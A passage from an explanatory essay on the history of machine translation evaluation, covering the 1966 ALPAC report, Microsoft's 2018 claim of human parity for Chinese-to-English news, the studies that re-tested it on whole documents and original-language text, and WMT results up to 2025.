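ALPAC defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, it said, nobody had yet machine-translated general scientific text, and there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system.

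The report printed extracts from four recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system listed alternatives for the reader to choose from, such as "clear/plain", and another left many words in Russian. A third translated the Russian name for guinea pigs almost literally, as "the maritime piglets". ALPAC then printed some of the 1954 sentences and remarked that they were easier to read than the output of ten years later.

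Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had chosen, while the later systems were given an ordinary article with no preparation. He adds that two of the four were still experimental. He is right that the comparison can't show the field had gone backwards. But it was sound as a warning about demonstrations, and ALPAC did describe the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected" and call such early results "deceptively encouraging".

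The committee still recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without judging it by any foreseeable benefit to practical translation. This support could include experiments in translation. The committee also wanted work on better ways to evaluate translations, faster production and computer aids for human translators. It was impressed by a West German military agency where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators using ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those using the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors.

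Before publication, some of the academy's members feared that the report would end support for computational linguistics too. At their request, Pierce wrote a statement, printed at the front of the report, that recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the field at four or five centres.

### What happened to the field

Many people read the report as a judgement on what machines could ever do. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) presented it as a victory for "plain untransistorized man" over the computer, and said the committee was so sceptical of machines ever equalling human translators that it did not advocate spending on further research. *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reported that bad publicity had left the future of the twelve-year-old technology uncertain.

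According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, and for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". In 1984 a conference panel was still discussing when the next ALPAC report might arrive. ALPAC put government spending over the previous decade at $20 million. Hutchins thinks only $12 to $13 million of this went to machine translation research in the United States, because the total included computer equipment, linguistics and $59,000 for the committee.

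It is harder to say how much of the decline the report caused. In *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, Hutchins says the report virtually ended US research for more than a decade, but in his 1996 article he warns that its impact "can be exaggerated". Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. The project at Wayne State University continued until 1972, and Lehmann and Stachowitz's at the University of Texas until 1975. The sponsors had set up the committee because they already had doubts, so they would probably have cut some of the funding even without the report.

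The report also did little visible damage to AI as a whole. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh agrees that funding for machine translation dried up after ALPAC, but finds that the AI community kept growing. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, but its growth suggests that few researchers treated failure at translation as a reason to give up on AI.

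### What the evidence supported

ALPAC had good evidence that machine translation in 1965 was poor, and that the agencies paying for it could get better translations from people, often for less. Hutchins faults the committee for considering only the US government's need for Russian documents and ignoring commerce, industry and other languages. That focus was reasonable for a committee advising US agencies, but its conclusion about usefulness therefore applied only to those agencies, and even for them it depended on a plentiful supply of cheap translators. The committee said its attitude might have been different had there been a pressing need.

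Other users had different needs, and a system could be useful to them without matching a good human translator. Hutchins (2005) notes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the Air Force installed a new system, Systran, in 1970, and that the European Commission adopted it in 1976 because it had more and more documents to translate. In the same year, a Canadian system called Météo began translating weather reports.

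The evidence for the forecast was weaker. Carroll's experiment showed how far machines were behind people, but with no earlier results on the same scale, it couldn't show how quickly they were improving. The committee relied instead on expert opinion, which was less bleak than the report's reputation suggests. Victor Yngve, who led the project at MIT, agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without human correction. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, and said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. ALPAC printed his letter and agreed that it was wise to press on "in the name of science".

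The report did not show that machine translation was hopeless. All the systems ALPAC tested relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, so their failures were little evidence against methods that nobody had yet tried on a large scale. The 2008 blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* argues that the committee expected progress to come mainly from detailed theories of grammar. About twenty years after the report, the success of statistical methods in speech recognition persuaded the US government to fund machine translation again, this time with methods that used large collections of text.

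The report was even weaker evidence about when general AI would arrive, or whether useful translation required it. Météo could only translate weather reports, but it was useful decades before general-purpose AI existed.

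## How Microsoft measured human parity in 2018

Microsoft's 2018 test was much like Carroll's experiment for ALPAC. People rated translations one sentence at a time without knowing which came from a machine. Carroll's human translations had all scored well above the machine ones, but in Microsoft's main result the best machine scored slightly higher than the best human translation.

### Two definitions of parity

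Hassan and colleagues first define human parity intuitively, saying that a machine has achieved it if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. They then define it statistically, saying that the machine has achieved parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores people give its translations of a test set and those they give human translations of the same set.

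Hassan and colleagues adopted the statistical definition as a "fair and principled" way to settle the question. The intuitive definition doesn't specify how many people have to agree, or about how many sentences. With the statistical one, researchers can collect scores from many raters on many sentences and apply a standard test. Hassan and colleagues point out that a system at parity in this sense need not be better than the human translators and will still make mistakes.

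The definition sets no minimum sample size, however, and a small sample can hide a real difference.

Both definitions rely on human judges. Hassan and colleagues considered automatic measures such as BLEU nearly useless for translations of this quality, because two correct translations of a sentence may share few words. For example, one of the study's human translations was Google Translate output that people had corrected. Measured against that version, Google Translate scored 47 BLEU and Microsoft's best-rated system scored 30. Against a human translation written from scratch, Google Translate scored 18 and Microsoft's system scored 21.

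### How the system worked

The team started with a Transformer and trained it on 18 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences. It scored 24.2 BLEU on the test set, where the best system in the 2017 WMT contest, from the Chinese company Sogou, had scored 26.4. The team then added several methods:

- Back-translation creates extra training pairs. A second model translates ordinary English sentences into Chinese, and the main model learns to turn this Chinese back into the original English. The Chinese may be clumsy, but the main model is learning to write genuine English. This raised the score to 25.6.
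- Dual learning resembles the way people check an online translation by translating it back. One model translates a Chinese sentence into English, and another estimates how likely the original Chinese is, given that English. The training rewards translations from which the original is easy to recover. The score rose to 26.5.
- Two-pass decoding lets the system revise. A standard Transformer chooses each English word knowing only the words before it. Here one part of the network writes a draft, and another part rewrites it with the whole draft in view. This brought the score to 27.4.

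The researchers also trained some models to agree with ones that write English sentences from right to left, which helps because an early mistake in a sentence tends to cause later ones. They trained others on an additional 35 or 50 million sentence pairs, after filtering out poor translations.

Finally, the team combined the models. Combo-6, the version raters scored highest, used nine of them and reached 28.4 BLEU. Each model produced eight translations of a sentence, and another program picked one of the 72 candidates, partly by translating each back into Chinese and comparing the result with the original.

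All this made the system slow. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation Enabling Human Parity Innovations In the Cloud* (2019) calls it a "complex, heavyweight research system" unsuitable for live translation. Microsoft brought most of the improvements into its products more than a year after the announcement, by training smaller models to imitate the large ones.

### The test

The test set, newstest2017, consists of about 2,000 sentences from online newspapers. WMT had published it with a human reference translation, which Hassan and colleagues knew contained errors. They had also found that crowd workers who produce such references often use online translation, and that many seem to have "only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages". They therefore ordered two more translations from commercial vendors, one made by people correcting Google Translate's output and the other by translators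 working from scratch, who were told not to use online translation.

The raters compared these three human translations with the output of six systems: three of Microsoft's combinations, Sogou's 2017 entry, and the October 2017 versions of Microsoft's and Google's public translation services.

Microsoft used direct assessment. A rater saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. At WMT in 2017, raters had compared each translation with the human reference instead. Microsoft used the Chinese original so that a bad reference couldn't distort the scores. This required bilingual raters, whom Microsoft hired through crowdsourcing. They judged each sentence without the rest of the article, and critics soon challenged that choice.

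Each evaluation round had 15 raters working about two hours each, and three raters scored each translation. The team occasionally showed them a deliberately damaged translation and threw out the scores of anyone who failed to notice. The people who built the systems had no access to the new human translations, and Christian Federmann, the co-author who helped develop the rating software, did not help build the systems. Hassan and colleagues published the translations and every individual score, so other researchers could check the claim.

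### The scores

The main result combines three rounds and includes at least 1,827 assessments of each system.

| Translation | Average score | Average z-score | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Combo-6 | 69.0 | 0.237 | 1 |
| New human translation, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 | 1 |
| Microsoft, Combo-5 | 68.9 | 0.216 | 1 |
| Microsoft, Combo-4 | 68.6 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 | 2 |
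| Sogou, 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 | 3 |
| Original WMT human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 | 3 |
| Microsoft's public service | 56.0 | −0.398 | 4 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 | 4 |

Z-scores correct for differences in raters' strictness by measuring how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the rater's own average. Suppose a strict rater averages 50 and a generous one averages 75, each with a standard deviation of 20. A 60 from the strict rater and an 85 from the generous one both become +0.5. Because of this correction, the new human translation ranks above Combo-5 despite a lower average raw score.

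Every system in a cluster significantly outperforms every system in the clusters below it. To compare two systems, the researchers ranked all their scores together and tested whether one system's scores tended to rank higher than the other's by more than chance would easily explain, using the usual 5% threshold. The finding of parity is that the new human translation shares the top cluster with Microsoft's three combinations.

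The result depended heavily on which human translation the system was compared with. The new human translation beat the original WMT one by 0.335 standard deviations, about twenty times the gap between Combo-6 and the new translation. If the team had used only the original, it could have announced that its system was significantly better than humans. Slator, a translation industry news site, noticed that Sogou's 2017 system was statistically level with the original translation. By Microsoft's definition, Sogou had already reached parity with that translation.

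The 1,827 assessments also came from a smaller set of sentences. All three rounds used the same sentences and nearly the same raters. If three people scored each sentence in each round, the assessments covered only about 200 different sentences, a tenth of the test set.

Hassan and colleagues checked for this by running three more rounds, each on a new sample of sentences. Microsoft's systems stayed in the top cluster in all three, but the new human translation came first each time, ahead of Combo-6 by 0.035, 0.104 and 0.075 standard deviations. It had also come first in two of the three original rounds. Each new round had only 600 to 650 assessments per system. By a rough calculation that treats the assessments as independent, a gap would need to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant.

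The researchers chose not to pool scores from different samples, because z-scores are less reliable when raters have not all seen the same sentences. That was reasonable, but it left the three rounds in which the human translation did best out of the main table. In a simple average over the four samples, Combo-6 is about 0.05 standard deviations behind the new human translation. On these numbers, the machine was very close to it and probably slightly worse.

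In a sample of 500 sentences translated by Combo-6, the team found wrong words in 7.6%, bad grammar in 6.3%, missing words in 5.5% and errors in names in 4.4%. They gave no matching figures for the human translations, so these percentages alone can't show whether the machine made more mistakes than people did.

### The announcement and the press

Other companies made similar claims around the same time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) called some of the system's translations of simple, isolated sentences "nearly indistinguishable" from human ones. But Google was more cautious than Microsoft. Its researchers reported that people still scored higher than the system when translating from Chinese to English, by 4.64 to 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, wrote that machine translation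 was "by no means solved". The translation company SDL (2018) announced in June that professional translators had labelled over 90% of its Russian-to-English output as perfect.

Microsoft (2018) called its result a "historic milestone". The announcement kept the main limits by specifying sentences from news articles and a particular test set. It also quoted caveats from two group leaders. Ming Zhou said the researchers had yet to test the system on news as it came out, and Tie-Yan Liu said nobody knew whether machines would ever translate any text in any pair of languages as well as a person. But the announcement made the raters sound more expert than they were by calling the paper's crowd workers "outside bilingual language consultants".

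Press reports often gave the limits of the claim only after the headline. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft claims breakthrough with AI that translates news* (2018) began with an AI that could translate "text with the same accuracy as a human", and only then mentioned Chinese news. Slator complained that mainstream technology sites, including TechRadar, had taken the claim at face value. This was a little unfair to TechRadar, whose *Microsoft’s new AI translates Chinese-to-English as well as a human translator* has an unqualified headline but ends by saying that human-level translation outside a simple test was still some way off.

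Engadget's *Microsoft says its AI can translate Chinese as well as a human* (2018) sensibly noted that Microsoft relied on a single test of news stories, and suggested trying the system on social media posts, with their slang and grammatical mistakes. But it also argued that translation is hard because there is rarely one right answer, and that "if an AI can master that, it can master many tasks". Microsoft's system was a counterexample, since it could only translate. Zhou had made the more defensible claim that the team's training methods might be useful elsewhere in AI. One of those methods, dual learning, had already worked on tasks such as classifying images and answering questions, though researchers had to train a separate system for each.

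## What changed when experts judged whole documents

By the end of August 2018, two teams had re-tested the translations that Microsoft released with its claim of parity, and a third followed in 2019. All three found that the human translations were better, but each team changed several things about the test at once. Some changes, such as removing test sentences that favour the machine, corrected a mistake, while others, such as asking for consistency across a whole article, set a harder standard, though one that most readers would want.

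### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that Microsoft's raters had overlooked errors because they saw only one sentence at a time. They recruited eight professional translators, with almost 14 years' experience on average, through the online marketplace ProZ. Each translator compared Microsoft's highest-rated translation with the new human one and either picked the better or declared a tie. They did this for 50 news articles, which averaged about eight sentences, and for 104 single sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version that expressed its meaning more adequately. The other four saw only the English versions and chose the one in better English.

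To catch careless raters, the researchers added items in which they had shuffled most of the words in one translation. The raters preferred the intact version in all but 6 of 168 cases.

| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
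| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged meaning one sentence at a time, they favored the machine translation, but not significantly, which fits Microsoft's result. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

One six-sentence article shows how this can happen. It was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only a single sentence about "WeChat Move" has little reason to object, because that is a plausible name for an app. Someone reading the whole article would think it was about three different apps.

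Pronouns can go wrong in the same way. Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear, but English usually needs one. Suppose an article introduces a mayor as a woman, and a later sentence translates word for word as "Yesterday announced resignation." On its own, "He announced his resignation yesterday" is a good translation. A rater can only tell that it is wrong by looking back at the start of the article.

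Microsoft's system also translated each sentence separately, so it could keep a name consistent across a document only by luck. Raters who saw single sentences could not penalise inconsistencies.

The 2018 system failed this harder test, but its errors don't suggest that the cause was a lack of general intelligence. To call an app by the same name six times, a program needs access to its own earlier sentences, but no knowledge of cars or phones. People who think translation is AI-complete can still point to the failure.

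The evidence that context changed the verdict on meaning is also weaker than it looks in the table. Excluding ties, raters preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 judgements of whole articles, but four people judged each article, so there were only 50 articles. By majority verdict, the human translation won 25 articles, the machine won 16, and 9 were ties. Two equally good translations would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The single-sentence figures for meaning come from only two of the four raters, because the other two had already read some of the same sentences in the articles. The two remaining raters did shift in the expected direction, preferring the machine for 50% of sentences but only 36% of articles.

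The evidence on the quality of the English is stronger. The majority preferred the human translation for 33 articles and the machine's for 12, a gap that chance does not plausibly explain. Raters also preferred the human English when they judged single sentences, so the lack of context cannot fully explain why Microsoft found no difference. Microsoft had asked its raters only how accurately a translation conveyed the meaning. Läubli and colleagues add that most of the raters who judged meaning in their own study were native Chinese speakers, who may have been comfortable with translations that followed the Chinese closely.

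### Professionals and non-experts

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) gave the same translations to two professional translators and three language-technology researchers. One translator was a native speaker of English and the other of Chinese. The researchers were native Chinese speakers who spoke English well but had no translation qualifications. For each sentence, all five ranked the new human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. They worked through each article in order and could see the Chinese sentences just before and after the one they were judging.

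The researchers turned these rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates players' strength from their wins and losses. For articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's system 1.20 based on the professionals' rankings. Based on the non-experts' rankings, they scored 1.32 and 0.94. The difference was statistically significant only for the professionals.

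A likely explanation is that non-experts overlook small errors, so any two decent translations look alike to them. Toral and colleagues cite an earlier 11-language project in which crowd workers corrected very little in the machine translations and rated them higher than professionals did.

The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the professionals reached 0.25 and the non-experts 0.13 on the 18 articles that everyone completed. The gap was smaller over all 49 articles, where the two professionals reached 0.27 and the two non-experts who finished reached 0.20. Even professionals disagree a good deal about which of two translations is better, and with only two of them in the study, one unusual rater could have accounted for much of the difference between the groups. A much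 larger study at Google provided better evidence about expertise three years later.

### Chinese that began as English

The most serious flaw in the 2018 test was that about half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences had been translated from English. WMT's organisers had commissioned Chinese translations of English news articles so they could use the same sentence pairs to test systems in both directions. Microsoft's system then translated this Chinese back into English.

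Linguists call the typical language of translated text translationese. Translators tend to simplify, to spell out what the original only implied and to choose conventional phrases over unusual ones. All of this helps a machine, which then meets fewer rare words and fewer ambiguities. To check that the two halves of the test set differed, Toral and colleagues took about 22,000 words from each and divided the number of different words by the total. The result was 0.193 for the original Chinese and 0.171 for the translated Chinese, so the original had a 13% more varied vocabulary. (The articles also covered different subjects, which may explain some of this.)

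In *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) split the scores behind Microsoft's main result by each sentence's original language.

| Original language of the sentence | Different sentences | Human translation | Microsoft, Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

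Microsoft's tie was the average of two opposite results. The human translation scored higher on news originally written in Chinese, but the machine scored higher on text that had been translated into Chinese from English. The machine's score was 9.5 points higher on the translated text than on the original Chinese, and the human translation's was only 2.9 points higher.

The human lead on original Chinese was not significant in these figures because they covered so few sentences. It was significant when Toral and colleagues pooled all the scores Microsoft had released, including those from the extra rounds. In their own experiment, the human translation was also significantly better on original Chinese, while the machine translation was slightly but not significantly better on translated Chinese.

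Other systems had the same problem as Microsoft's. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) found that nearly all the systems entered in WMT in 2017 and 2018 scored higher when the source text had itself been translated from the target language. The average advantage ranged from less than 2 points out of 100 for Russian to English to 18 points for English to Latvian. For most language pairs this hardly changed the ranking of the systems, because they all benefited. It matters much more when systems are compared with a human translation, which benefits less. WMT stopped using such source text in 2019.

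Toral and colleagues also had doubts about the human translations. One headline in the test set was originally written in English as "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). It had been translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's human translator translated it back as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which doesn't mention a loft. The machine produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", which both professional raters preferred.

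Examples like that led the researchers to guess that the translator was inexperienced or had been correcting machine output. They had no direct evidence, and Microsoft had told the agency not to use online translation. But if the guess is right, the machine translation was judged worse than even a weak human translation on text originally written in Chinese.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

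Under Microsoft's definition, any test that finds no significant difference shows parity, even if the sample was too small to reveal one.

Suppose readers prefer the human translation 56% of the time. If they compare 50 texts, a typical result is 28 wins for the human and 22 for the machine. Two equally good translations would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time, so the difference is not significant and the machine counts as having reached parity. If they compare 1,000 texts and the quality of the translations stays the same, a typical result is 560 to 440. Equally good translations would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 5,000 tries, so the machine no longer counts as having reached parity.

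To count as significantly better at the usual 5% threshold, the human translation would have to win at least 33 of the 50 comparisons, or 66%. With 1,000 comparisons, 532 wins would be enough. With only five, even a 5–0 win for the human translation would count as parity, because one of two equally good translations would win all five about 6% of the time.

A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Graham and colleagues calculated the power of WMT's standard test for many sample sizes. These are their figures for a case like the one above, where the human translation scores higher than the machine's 56% of the time.

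| Different translations rated | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| 55 | 19% |
| 110 | 34% |
| 220 | 59% |
| 385 | 82% |
| 825 | 99% |

The difference in Microsoft's data was about this size. On the 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation outscored the company's best systems roughly 55% or 56% of the time. A test on 92 sentences had at most about a one-in-three chance of detecting such a difference. Microsoft collected repeated ratings of the same sentences, but these could not make up for having so few sentences. More ratings of one sentence give a better estimate of how good that translation is, but they don't show how well the system translates other sentences.

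Graham and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a larger sample. They used only text originally written in Chinese, showed the sentences in order within each article, and collected scores for about 900 different sentences per translation. The raters were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the researchers discarded about half of the assessments because they came from workers who failed quality checks. The human translation averaged 80.3 out of 100 and Microsoft's system 76.5, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Professional raters make a test more sensitive, but non-experts can also detect the difference if they rate enough sentences and the source text was originally written in Chinese.

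The workers also gave each article a single overall score. The human translation led again, by 78.9 to 76.0, but with only about 110 articles the difference was not significant. A company that had collected only these scores could have announced parity by Microsoft's definition, even though the system fell short of parity on the sentence scores.

An equivalence test is a better way to argue for parity. Researchers choose in advance a difference too small to matter, say three points out of 100, and then show that the real difference is very probably smaller. This gives them a reason to use large samples instead of small ones, because a small sample leaves a wide range of possible differences and makes parity harder to establish.

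### Five recommendations

The two teams that had criticised Microsoft's test in 2018 then worked together. Hassan and colleagues had counted errors only in the machine's translations. Läubli and colleagues compared both in 2020 and found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations. They made five recommendations for anyone comparing machines with human translators:

- Choose professional translators as raters.
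- Evaluate whole documents instead of single sentences.
- Ask how good the language is, as well as how accurate the translation is.
- Do not edit the human translations heavily to make them read better, because this can make them less accurate.
- Use texts that people originally wrote in the source language.

Most of these changes make parity harder for a machine to reach, but there are good reasons for them whether the machine or the human translators win. People read whole articles, they care whether the English is well written, and Chinese newspapers mostly print articles originally written in Chinese. The case for testing on original texts is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what a good translation is. The case for judging whole documents depends partly on the purpose, since a shopper translating one line of a product description doesn't need consistency across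 paragraphs.

None of the five deals with sample size. Graham and colleagues cover it in their own checklist, where they ask researchers to plan for at least 80% power, to report how many different translations they tested as well as how many ratings they collected, and to draw conclusions only about the languages and kind of text they used.

### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error they found and record its type and severity, details that a single score out of 100 leaves out. The Google researchers adapted an existing scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which errors add points and lower scores are better. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, adds 5. A passage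 too garbled to pick out individual errors adds 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases, each a minor error, scores 7.

They applied this to ten translations of each of two test sets from the 2020 WMT contest, including two or three by humans. Three professionals marked each sentence. They could see the rest of the document but did not know which system had produced the translation. For comparison, other professionals and crowd workers scored the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

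The table gives results for four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations. The machine translations are from VolcTrans, which had the fewest errors of any machine, and THUNLP.

| Translation | Rank in the WMT contest | Rank from crowd workers | Rank from professionals | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5.03 |
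| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5.34 |

WMT's raters had ranked Human B last of the nine translations they judged. The professionals ranked both human translations ahead of every machine, whether they used the simple scale or marked errors. The third and fourth columns give the most informative comparison, because both groups used the same scale on the same translations. The crowd workers' favourite was a machine that the professionals ranked seventh. The professionals gave three ratings per sentence and the crowd workers gave one, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal in averages over 2,000 sentences.

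The English-to-German results were similar. In the official contest the three human translations had come first, fourth and tenth out of ten. The professionals put them first, second and third, with error scores of 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, against 2.02 for the best machine.

The weight given to major errors hardly affects whether humans or machines score better. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. In Chinese to English, almost the whole gap between humans and machines came from major errors, which added 2.71 penalty points to Human A's score and 4.26 to VolcTrans's. Minor errors added 0.74 and 0.79. By a rough calculation, both human translations would still score better than the mach​ines if a major error counted no more than a minor one.

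However, the human translations' penalty of 2.71 points means they had roughly one major error in every two sentences. A machine at parity with these translators would also make serious mistakes often.

### Replies to the critics

One defence of the 2018 claim is that Hassan and colleagues limited it to one test set and so claimed no more than they had shown. Läubli and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that Microsoft had followed the best practice of the time. They added that the two studies could disagree without either making an error, because they tested different things.

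This is a fair answer to the complaints about raters and context, but a weaker one to the complaint about translationese, because a claim about translating Chinese news should be tested on news originally written in Chinese. Graham and colleagues were equally careful about their own result. They said it showed that one system had fallen short of human performance on one test set, and that this did not justify concluding the same about machine translation in general.

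On the original Chinese sentences in Microsoft's data, crowd workers gave Google Translate 48.5, Microsoft's system 64.3 and the human translation 67.1. Microsoft's system, which could only translate, had therefore closed about 85% of the gap between an ordinary online service and a professional translator. This casts some doubt on the AI-complete view, though it doesn't refute it, as a narrow system clearly at parity would.

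*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) complicates the advice about documents. The researchers tested a method that WMT now uses, in which raters see a whole document but mark errors and give a score separately for each segment (a sentence or paragraph). They made scrambled documents by taking each segment from a different translation system, so that names, terms and levels of politeness changed between segments. Ten professional translators rated scrambled documents, normal documents and isolated segments. They made 18,420 judgements of translations from English into Korean, a language in which politeness affects the grammar and writers often omit pronouns.

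If raters took account of the surrounding text, the scrambled documents should have scored lower than the normal ones, but they averaged 86.9 out of 100 and the normal ones averaged 86.1. An equivalence test with a margin of three points confirmed that any real difference was small. Raters also didn't mark more errors in the scrambled documents, or mark errors near the joins between segments.

People notice inconsistency in a translation when someone asks about it. Kim and colleagues showed people 102 pairs of passages and asked which one in each pair read like the work of a single translator, and people picked the normal version 87% of the time. But a form that asks for a score per segment gives raters nowhere to record the inconsistency. If a translation uses three names for the same app in one article, each sentence may still deserve a high mark.

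This helps to interpret the earlier results. In 2018, Läubli and colleagues asked raters for one verdict on a whole article, so inconsistency could count against the machine. Graham and colleagues' significant result came from scores for individual sentences, although raters could see the whole article. Kim and colleagues' finding suggests that this context may have contributed little, and that the original Chinese and the larger sample accounted for most of the result. The same doubt applies less strongly to Freitag and colleagues' study, because it told raters to pay particular attention to context and Kim and colleagues did not test MQM. Kim and colleagues' experiment also covered only one language pair and 23 documents. It made texts inconsistent by mixing systems, which does not reproduce errors that a single system makes, such as giving the mayor the wrong pronoun.

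LLMs can still make such errors, even though they can read the whole article before they start to translate. Mohammed and Niculae (2025), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, compared nine LLMs with two older translation networks and found that the LLMs translated documents better overall but did not translate pronouns better, so a system's average quality can improve without improvement on the words that require context.

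It is also no longer clear that people are the right judges. Freitag and colleagues found that automatic metrics built on pre-trained networks could agree with the professionals better than crowd workers did. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025), Lorenzo Proietti and colleagues found that the best metrics often did as well as human raters or better, but they advised against concluding that metrics have reached parity. Developers train many of these metrics to imitate human scores, so the metrics can learn to miss the same errors the raters miss. Kim and colleagues tested 14 metrics, including several that process the whole text at once, on their scrambled documents. Every metric ranked the translation systems in the same order as it had for the normal documents.

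## How machine translation compares with human translators now

On ordinary text in widely used languages, the best machine translations are now about as good as the human translations that WMT commissions for its tests, and in some tests they are better. Human translators still seem to write more natural sentences, and they are better at translating recorded speech and sentences that are easy to mistranslate. General-purpose LLMs closed most of the gap.

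### From 2019 to 2024

The first parity claims after Microsoft's were also for dedicated translation systems. In 2019 WMT's organisers called a Facebook system's English-to-German output "super-human" because raters had scored it above the human translation. In 2020 Antonio Toral had professional translators who could see the whole text re-judge this and two other results from the 2019 contest. He upheld only one claim, parity for English to German. Even that looks doubtful, because the human translations were clearly better than the machine translations in Freitag and colleagues' study of the 2020 contest. In 2020 Martin Popel and colleagues reported that a system trained only to translate between English and Czech conveyed the meaning of news stories better than a professional agency did, although raters found the agency's Czech more fluent.

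Human translations usually ranked above machine translations until around 2024. Each year WMT, a machine translation evaluation, has experts mark errors in some of the translations, including the human reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports how the reference ranked. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it ranked second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two English-to-German references ranked sixth and ninth of 19.

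Ranks can exaggerate a fall like this, since neighbours in a ranking may be statistically tied. WMT therefore also sorts translations into clusters, as Microsoft did, and the top one is called the "winning cluster". Translations in the same cluster can still differ significantly. Suppose a human translation scores 90 and two machines score 88 and 86. If the test can't separate 90 from 88, or 88 from 86, all three share a cluster, even if 90 is significantly better than 86. Sharing the winning cluster with a machine is therefore weak evidence of parity. A human translation falling outside that cluster is stronger evidence of a difference, because every translation inside it scored significantly higher.

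Human translators still did fairly well in the 2024 WMT rankings. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) put the human reference in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose LLM, was in the winning cluster for 9.

### Harder tests in 2025

The organisers made the 2025 contest harder and avoided most of the weaknesses of the 2018 test. They used whole documents originally written in the source language and hired professional annotators. For most language pairs, the annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA).

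To find difficult texts, the organisers used a program that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, and kept the news, speech and social media documents with the lowest predicted quality. For English news they collected opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reports. The program learned from scores given to machine translations, so any bias in the selection should have favoured the human translators.

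Kocmi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the human reference translation was in the winning cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other 9, at least one machine translation system was significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the winning cluster for 14 pairs.

This is much stronger evidence than Microsoft had. It covers many languages and several kinds of text, and it rests on finding significant differences rather than on failing to find them. The main doubt concerns the human translations. WMT usually has one human reference translation per language pair, and the quality of these references varies a lot. In 2023, by Kim and colleagues' figures, the Chinese-to-English reference ranked 12th of 16, with errors in 87% of its segments, while the references for the other two pairs ranked first. A machine that beats a reference may therefore have beaten a translation much worse than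 a good translator with enough time would produce.

Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Fiction was the easiest, although Hofstadter had expected literature to be among the last things machines could handle. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, so this result is weak evidence of how well machines translate serious novels.

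### Accuracy and fluency

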